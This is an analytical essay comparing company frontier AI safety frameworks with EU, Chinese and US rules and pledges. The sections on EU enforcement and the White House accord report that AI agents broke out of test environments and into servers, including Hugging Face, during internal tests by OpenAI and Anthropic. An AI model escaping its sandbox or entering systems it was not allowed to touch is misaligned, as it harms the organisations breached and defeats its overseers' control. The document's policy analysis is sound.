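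OpenAI can also amend the legal framework, but it must publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. It presents these changes to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. The *Change record* (2026) from Conduct Atlas, a service that tracks company terms, lists only formatting changes to the framework's web page in September 2026.

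### Who decides, and what rivals can change

Anthropic also leaves legal requirements to separate documents, so its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is purely voluntary. On 2 December 2026, the company's website still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. The table compares that version with Google's April 2026 framework and OpenAI's two frameworks.

| Framework | Risks covered | Who decides | Is a pause promised? | Can rivals' conduct loosen it? |
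|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Company leadership, on advice from an internal safety group; a board committee oversees | Yes, at the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Yes, under stated conditions |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Refers to the Preparedness Framework | No release while risk is unacceptable | No such clause |
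| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Only in two situations that depend on competitors | Yes, by design |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | "The appropriate governance function" | No release while risk is unacceptable; development may often continue | Yes, as a factor in judging risk |

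Anthropic's frontier safety policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. If a Claude model produced Astra's results, those results alone would not cross any of the policy's thresholds. Anthropic says it handles other risks through its usage policy and other work, but a customer could not use the frontier safety policy to predict what Anthropic would do with such a model.

In all of these frameworks, the people who decide on release work for the company. Google does not identify them by job title, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the governance section thin. Unusually, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models already posing similar risks. The trust is a body of outsiders that helps choose the board.

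All three companies let rivals' behaviour affect their decisions, but in different ways. OpenAI's clause is the narrowest. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that the company may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

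When Google assesses the risk of releasing a model, it considers whether similar models are already public. If one is available with few protections, Google may conclude that its own release adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since an attacker would use the other model instead. But if two companies reason this way about each other, each can cite the other's weak safeguards to justify its own, although the public would be safer if both improved.

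Anthropic promises to delay development and release in only two situations, both involving a model that could largely automate AI research. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it is safe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The most likely situation is probably a close race in which at least one developer is careless. Anthropic does not promise a delay in that case, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" one.

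### Other American and Chinese developers

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks in 2025, and may have revised them since. In those editions, Meta covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome, which lets it discount dangers that already exist elsewhere. Microsoft covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and left the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. It promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, which was the plainest promise of the four. Amazon covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and promised to withhold a model that crossed a threshold until it had suitable safeguards.

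xAI's August 2025 edition covered malicious use and loss of control, and it used actual numbers. One condition for release was that a model lie in fewer than half of the cases in a test of honesty under pressure. This is easier to check than any phrase about acceptable risk, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass. A precise threshold is only as demanding as the number the company chooses.

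The closest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" mark intolerable risk. A developer may release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring, must strengthen its safeguards between the lines, and should suspend development or deployment above the red line. The framework is only a recommendation to developers in general.

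Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent do not appear to have published comparable frontier safety frameworks. The joint commitments they signed in December 2024 include rigorous testing but do not set a capability level at which a signatory must hold back a model. A customer can therefore ask Huawei whether it tested a model, but there is no published rule for what Huawei must do if the results are bad.

### Should companies write these rules themselves?

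The case for letting companies decide on release is that developers know their models best and testing methods change faster than legislation. The objection is that a company can rewrite its own rules when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's policy is a good test of both arguments because the company has kept a public record of changes to it since 2023.

Some of the early changes support the case for company rules. The first version of Anthropic's framework called for tests every three months, with a safety margin of a factor of six in effective computing power, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late, had left some basic techniques out of other rounds, and could not confidently measure the margin. It extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed factor.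 A statute with the same factor would have required companies to certify a margin that nobody knew how to measure.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that could help people make biological weapons. The standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 also excluded other sophisticated insiders, so the company no longer had to protect its model weights against them. Anthropic argued that misuse was more likely to come from users who tricked the model than from the few employees able to steal it. That may well be right, but eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the standard, and an outsider could not tell whether new analysis or an approaching deadline had prompted the change.

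The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, went much further. The previous edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company had originally promised to pause if it could not put such safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 turned most of this into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It concedes in the July 2026 text that this situation "has not yet arisen".

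*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence from inside Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points are fair, because the reservation was in the text but the policy was widely read as a firm promise.

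Developers' technical knowledge does not justify this revision. A developer knows better than a legislator whether a safety margin is measurable, but it has no special authority on how much risk the public should bear so that it can keep up with competitors. Anthropic partly agrees, since its policy states that third-party oversight of all relevant developers would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations.

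Many revisions mix the two kinds of question. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is one example, and it matters because both promises to delay depend on it. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the overall pace must actually accelerate. If progress would have slowed to half its former speed without AI, and AI tools only restore that speed, the model has not crossed the threshold, even though AI has doubled the pace. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, which is a defensible aim. Yet in February the company had written that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". When models are close to a threshold, even a well-argued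 clarification can determine whether they cross it.

The rewrite did add useful disclosure. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months and, about once a year, commission an outside review of whether it followed its procedures. It also sets public goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one of these, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. However, the company grades its own progress and can change the goals.

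A company may also do more than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the company's latest steps as "voluntary and unilateral", so Anthropic can presumably end them without anyone else's agreement.

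Another of these steps is a ban on using any frontier-advancing model for AI research during the first 14 days after its training. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from a dangerous level, in which case the waiting periods would add up to only 12 weeks. The rule is at least specific enough for someone with access to Anthropic's records to check.

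## Rules set by the state: the EU AI Act and Chinese regulation

Anthropic could drop its 14-day rule without breaking any law. A state can take that freedom away, but not every official text does so. A rule binds a company only if it meets five tests: it defines a duty precisely enough to check whether the company has performed it, it specifies who owes the duty, its start date has passed, an authority has the power to investigate, and a breach carries a penalty.

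Some EU and Chinese rules on AI meet all five tests, while others are not much better than a decree that says only "AI developers must keep their models secure from 2027". Such a decree would set a start date and roughly identify who must obey. But officials would have no power to inspect anything, and a company that left its weights on an open server would face no fine.

### Whom the EU AI Act covers

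The EU AI Act regulates systems and models separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. Most of the rules for systems apply to high-risk ones, while the rules for models apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

| Test | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, often to an "appropriate" level | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most capable models, also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
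| Who owes it | Providers and deployers | Providers |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Authority | Mostly national authorities | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Penalty | For most breaches, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The provider of a general-purpose model has the extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters by the tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, while training it on 20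 trillion tokens would bring it to 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

Counting training operations makes it unusually clear who owes a duty, because a developer can do the calculation before it starts training. The count is a cruder measure of danger, because a developer who finds a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the model then falls below the threshold, the duties depend on the Commission noticing how capable it is.

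Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give other firms the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under an open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure, according to the summary in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

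An official can easily check whether a training summary exists, but "adequate" security is as open to interpretation as "appropriate" robustness. The code of practice provides the detail, and companies do not have to sign it.

### New dates for high-risk systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. It came into force six days before the rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

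The EU's legislators gave two main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Both reasons are fair, because without standards a provider could hardly have told what the duty demanded, and without authorities nobody would have enforced it. If the rules had applied from the original date, they would have met the test of having a start date but done poorly on two other tests.

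The Omnibus also exempts many older systems from the high-risk requirements. If the provider has lawfully sold at least one copy before the new date, it can go on selling identical copies without meeting those requirements, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. If the maker of the invented hiring tool sells its first copy on 1 December 2027, it could sell the same version in 2035 with no risk management process or conformity assessment. This creates a poor incentive, because a firm keeps the exemption by leaving an ageing model alone and would probably soon lose it by retraining the model every few months. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

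Other changes affect the duties themselves. Companies once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must only "take measures to support" that knowledge, and the new text says they need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where it can limit some of the high-risk duties because existing product law already protects people well enough.

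In one area, though, the Omnibus turned a common company promise into law. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may supply an AI system in the EU that is intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, list filters and training the model to refuse among their examples of safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider that promises to "prevent misuse" must now show that its measures work against this one kind of misuse.

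### What the Commission can do to a model developer

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could punish a breach. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office also supervises systems whose provider built the underlying model, so it supervises OpenAI for both ChatGPT and the model inside it. The hiring tool's maker would normally answer to a national authority.

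The Commission usually starts by requesting documents and information. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the Commission's powers when it evaluates a model. The Commission can demand access to the source code, the weights and the servers that host the model, and it can ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may get more access than the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal the evaluators' activity, so that the provider cannot watch the test and adjust the model in response.

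These powers are strong on paper. An inspector could use them to check nearly every security measure in the code of practice and to rerun a company's own safety tests. The Commission can use them without first opening formal proceedings. In an urgent case where there is a risk of serious harm, it can block a model from the market on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the rules.

The Commission imposes fines through formal proceedings, in which it sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond in writing. Article 101 of the EU AI Act, *Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission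 must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but the breach can be as simple as an incomplete answer to a request for information.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company obeys an order. The developer with €20 billion in annual turnover would pay up to €2.7 million a day. A company under investigation may offer commitments, and if the AI Office makes them binding, the company can face financial penalties for breaking them.

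### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Zhang Ying (2026), in a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, writes that there were more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission has not published a list of recipients.

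Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests on 9 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they cover security first of all, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. On the same day, the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

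Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. Stanciuc says the two companies were sent requests in October, while Zhang says they received one in August. Both dates could be right if the AI Office sent a general request first and a specific one later.

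Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, it wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced proceedings or found that either company had broken the Act.

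### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

Both companies have an obvious defence, because the break-ins happened during internal tests and the Act exempts testing before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from a test. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer has put into service. Zhang reaches a similar conclusion from the definitions. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time, so a company that never supplies a model never takes on a provider's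 duties for it. Zhang regards this as a structural gap in the law.

The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a lab.

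The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power, but does not show where the Act grants it. The Act applies when a system is supplied, rather than when it causes harm. An agent that breaks into a server during testing has not been supplied to anyone, and the exemption has no exception for tests that go wrong. The exemption does exclude testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as deliberately trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which does not cover an accidental escape. Scannell therefore has the better reading on this point.

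The Commission has stronger arguments that do not depend on the escape. One is based on Recital 97, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The next sentence excludes models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so both sides can cite the recital. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot override an article, so the word "always" will not be enough on its own. The word "sole" may help the Commission more, since a developer that uses an unreleased model for its everyday work is no longer only researching it.

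The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, treats a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Models used purely for internal processes are exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. On this view, a company whose engineers write code every day with an unreleased frontier model already has duties under Article 55 for that model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house. This argument supports a case against OpenAI only if the company used the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in for something other than tests.

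The Commission could also rely on models that the companies had already released. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its supply and use. Lexis+, a legal information service, notes that the Commission has long held that some duties apply during development. For example, a provider must notify the Commission when it knows that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which can be before training ends. A defence lawyer would answer that "development" here means the development of a model that later goes on sale. That argument is plausible for a model the company never meant to release, but much weaker when a company tests a model already on the EU market, because the exemption covers only what happens before supply.

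Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would be a safer case than one based only on the escape. The result might still differ between models, since the companies were testing several.

Under Scannell's reading, a developer could run its most dangerous model for months with no duty under the Act, which would be a serious gap. The escape theory would only partly close it. If the Commission does not enforce during testing, it can punish a company whose model escapes, but it cannot require a stronger barrier beforehand. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. Whether it can evaluate a model that has only run in tests depends on how the courts resolve this dispute.

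### China's binding rules

China had binding rules on generative AI two years before the EU did. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover companies that offer text, image, audio or video generation to the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or internal use, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would raise the same problem under them. Ordinary laws against hacking would still apply in both China and the EU.

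A provider must use lawful training data, stop and correct illegal output, and explain its data and algorithms to inspectors on request. If its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, it must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. Regulators apply this requirement broadly, and most public chatbots go through both steps.

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms introduced algorithm filing. The company gives the CAC the algorithm's name, type and purpose, along with a self-assessment, within ten working days of starting the service. For generative AI, the CAC runs a second, more demanding procedure before launch. The company submits its assessment, its lists of blocked keywords and its test questions to the provincial office. Officials there try out the model and pass the file to the CAC for further review. The service can open to the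 public only after that review. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this procedure.

The main difference from the EU is that a Chinese chatbot has to satisfy an official before release. In the EU, the maker of the hiring tool can assess it alone and start selling, and a regulator may look at it later or never. Prior approval gives the Chinese rule force even where its wording is vague, because the company loses money every week that the official is not satisfied. It also gives officials a lot of discretion, and a company that disagrees with them has little practical means of appeal.

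| Test | 2023 measures | National security standard | AI Safety Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Lawful data, correction of illegal output, assessment and filing | Detailed checks, some with pass marks | Recommendations |
| Who owes it | Companies serving the public in mainland China | The same companies, if they use the standard | Nobody in particular |
| Start date | 15 August 2023 | 1 November 2025 | None; published in September 2024 |
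| Authority | The CAC and other ministries | None of its own, but regulators use it in assessments | None |
| Penalty | Warnings, suspension, and fines under other laws | Delay or failure in the filing procedure | None |

Other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law, set most of the fines for breaching the measures. The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with a new article on AI, which commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening the supervision of risks. The article places no duty on companies, so it fails the first test even though it is part of a statute. The same amendment raised the law's general fines to as much as 10 million yuan for the most serious security failures. That is 0.001% of turnover for a company with a turnover of 1 trillion yuan, roughly the size of Alibaba. Breaches of the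 personal data law carry fines of up to 5% of turnover, but an order to shut down is a bigger threat to most AI services.

The last column shows the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The framework covers more of Huawei's three aims than the measures do. It mentions the theft of model parameters, adversarial attacks, and the risk that AI might one day copy itself and try to seize control from people. It recommends that systems "should not provide services that go beyond the preset scope", which is close to fit with purpose. It also proposes registering systems above a certain level of computing capacity but does not specify the level. No one enforces the framework or its second version, released in September 2025.

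### A standard with pass marks

TC260 also manages the standard that assessors use, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies may legally ignore, whereas China's rules on labelling AI-generated content come with a mandatory standard. But according to its introduction, GB/T 45654 is intended for filing, testing and evaluation. Few companies would choose to ignore it, because they would then have to persuade the CAC by some other means that their services are safe.

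The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include infringement of copyright and privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Unlike Article 15 of the EU AI Act, it sets numbers:

| What the assessor checks | Size of the check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
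| Each source of training data | Random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | Sample from a bank of at least 2,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |

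A model could get a perfect score on the last check by refusing every question. The standard prevents this with two further banks of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse the questions in one bank and answer those in the other, which covers China's political system, history and culture, among other subjects. A TC260 document from February 2024, on which the standard builds, required a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of a sample from the second.

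These tests are specified clearly enough for an outsider to repeat, and the sample sizes are reasonable. The 2024 document called for at least 1,000 questions in the check on answers. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% has about a 3% chance of scoring 90% or higher on a random sample of 1,000 questions.

However, a high average can hide complete failure on one risk. The bank needs only 50 questions on a risk such as discrimination on grounds of health, so a model that failed all 50 and passed the other 1,950 would score 97.5%. A pass mark for each risk would catch this. Companies can also prepare for the test. The standard encourages them to collect questions that provoke risky answers, use them to improve the model, and test it again. If a company draws its assessment from the same questions, a high score may mean only that the model has learned them. The company has to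 update the assessment bank at least monthly, which helps if the new questions differ from those used to improve the model.

The bigger limitation is that all of the pass marks in the table concern content, so a chatbot could meet every one even if its weights were stored on a poorly protected server. To protect against attack, providers must regularly check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), monitor inputs for injection attacks, and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users, but the rules set no thresholds for these measures. For human oversight, providers must employ monitoring staff in numbers "appropriate to the scale of the service". A Chinese provider therefore has about as much room for interpretation as a European one on the security and control of the system itself.

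### The companies among the drafters

The standard lists 41 drafting organisations, including Huawei Cloud, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Ant Group, MiniMax and several other developers whose services have to pass the assessment. Including developers makes sense because a regulator that has never cleaned a training set would struggle to know how burdensome it is to check 4,000 items by hand, or how often a decent filter makes mistakes. European standards bodies rely on company experts for the same reason.

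The companies also had an interest in the result. Their own products must meet the 90% pass mark to launch, so they would prefer a mark that those products already meet. Strict paperwork can suit them too, because Alibaba can easily maintain a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries with weekly updates, while doing so is a burden for a start-up with ten employees.

There are some signs that the companies did not simply write the standard to suit themselves. The drafters also included state testing institutes, universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, none of which profits from lenient requirements. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, found that the final version has much more detail on good practice than an earlier draft, for example on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. But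 CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

The CAC could settle part of the question by publishing test results it already has. It names the services that complete the filing procedure but does not release their scores. If most models scored 99%, the 90% pass mark would be a formality. If many failed at the first attempt, it would be hard to argue that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu had set the mark for their own convenience.

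## From pledges to laws that bind companies to their own frameworks

Chinese regulators require chatbot makers to meet pass marks set by a standards committee. American states have instead required developers to write and follow their own safety rules, while the federal government has relied on pledges. A pledge, a code of practice and a state law can contain almost the same promise but carry different consequences for a company that breaks it.

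### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence".

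The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Some later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, but they mean the same business. SpaceX announced in February that it was buying xAI (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*), and later replaced the xAI brand with SpaceXAI, according to it-daily's *xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand*. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own frontier safety frameworks, are not among the six.

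Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
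2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The hacking clause responds to the summer's break-ins, since three of the six companies had disclosed test incidents of that kind. The outside auditor would be a real addition for companies whose own staff currently decide whether a model is safe to release. But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord does not set an audit standard.

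The pact has no legal force, and Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start, and the text leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

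The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed some on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
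| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The dates make part of the pledge easy to check, because from 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are. But the order is awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against. The board committee could also meet on the day the standards are due, when there would be almost no compliance to review. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold that meeting. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

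### Signing the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary too, but a company that refuses to sign it still has its duties under the AI Act. A signatory can rely on the code's measures to show that it has performed those duties, and the AI Office concentrates on whether it has followed the code. A non-signatory must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code and explain the gaps, and has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

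For example, the code requires signatories to review who may access the model weights at least every six months. A company outside the code could instead use software that withdraws unused permissions every night. That might well be safer, but the company would have to justify it without relying on the code.

Signing the code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, so the Commission must show that a company has breached the Act before it can impose a fine. It can take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. Both the code and the White House accord are voluntary, but the code has more legal force because it is backed by a statute with an enforcement authority and a penalty.

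By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

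### State laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's 2025 frontier AI act, SB 53, makes a company's own framework binding. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to The National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, analyzes the amended version. Illinois's SB 315 also requires a developer to publish and follow a framework, and adds an independent audit.

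| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The same |
| Who needs a framework | Developers of such models with over $500 million in revenue the year before | The same, from $500 million |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the regulator |
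| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The compute threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A company that only builds products on another company's frontier model has no duties under these provisions.

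California's law requires a company's framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, and the response to incidents. The law makes much of what companies had been doing voluntarily a requirement.

Developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical incidents. However, the penalty clause in SB 53 mentions only large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report critical incidents to California, but the act provides no fine for failing to do so.

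A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the state's law and can write detailed rules, a broad power that California did not give its Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also register with the New York office, renew the registration every two years and pay a share of the office's running costs.

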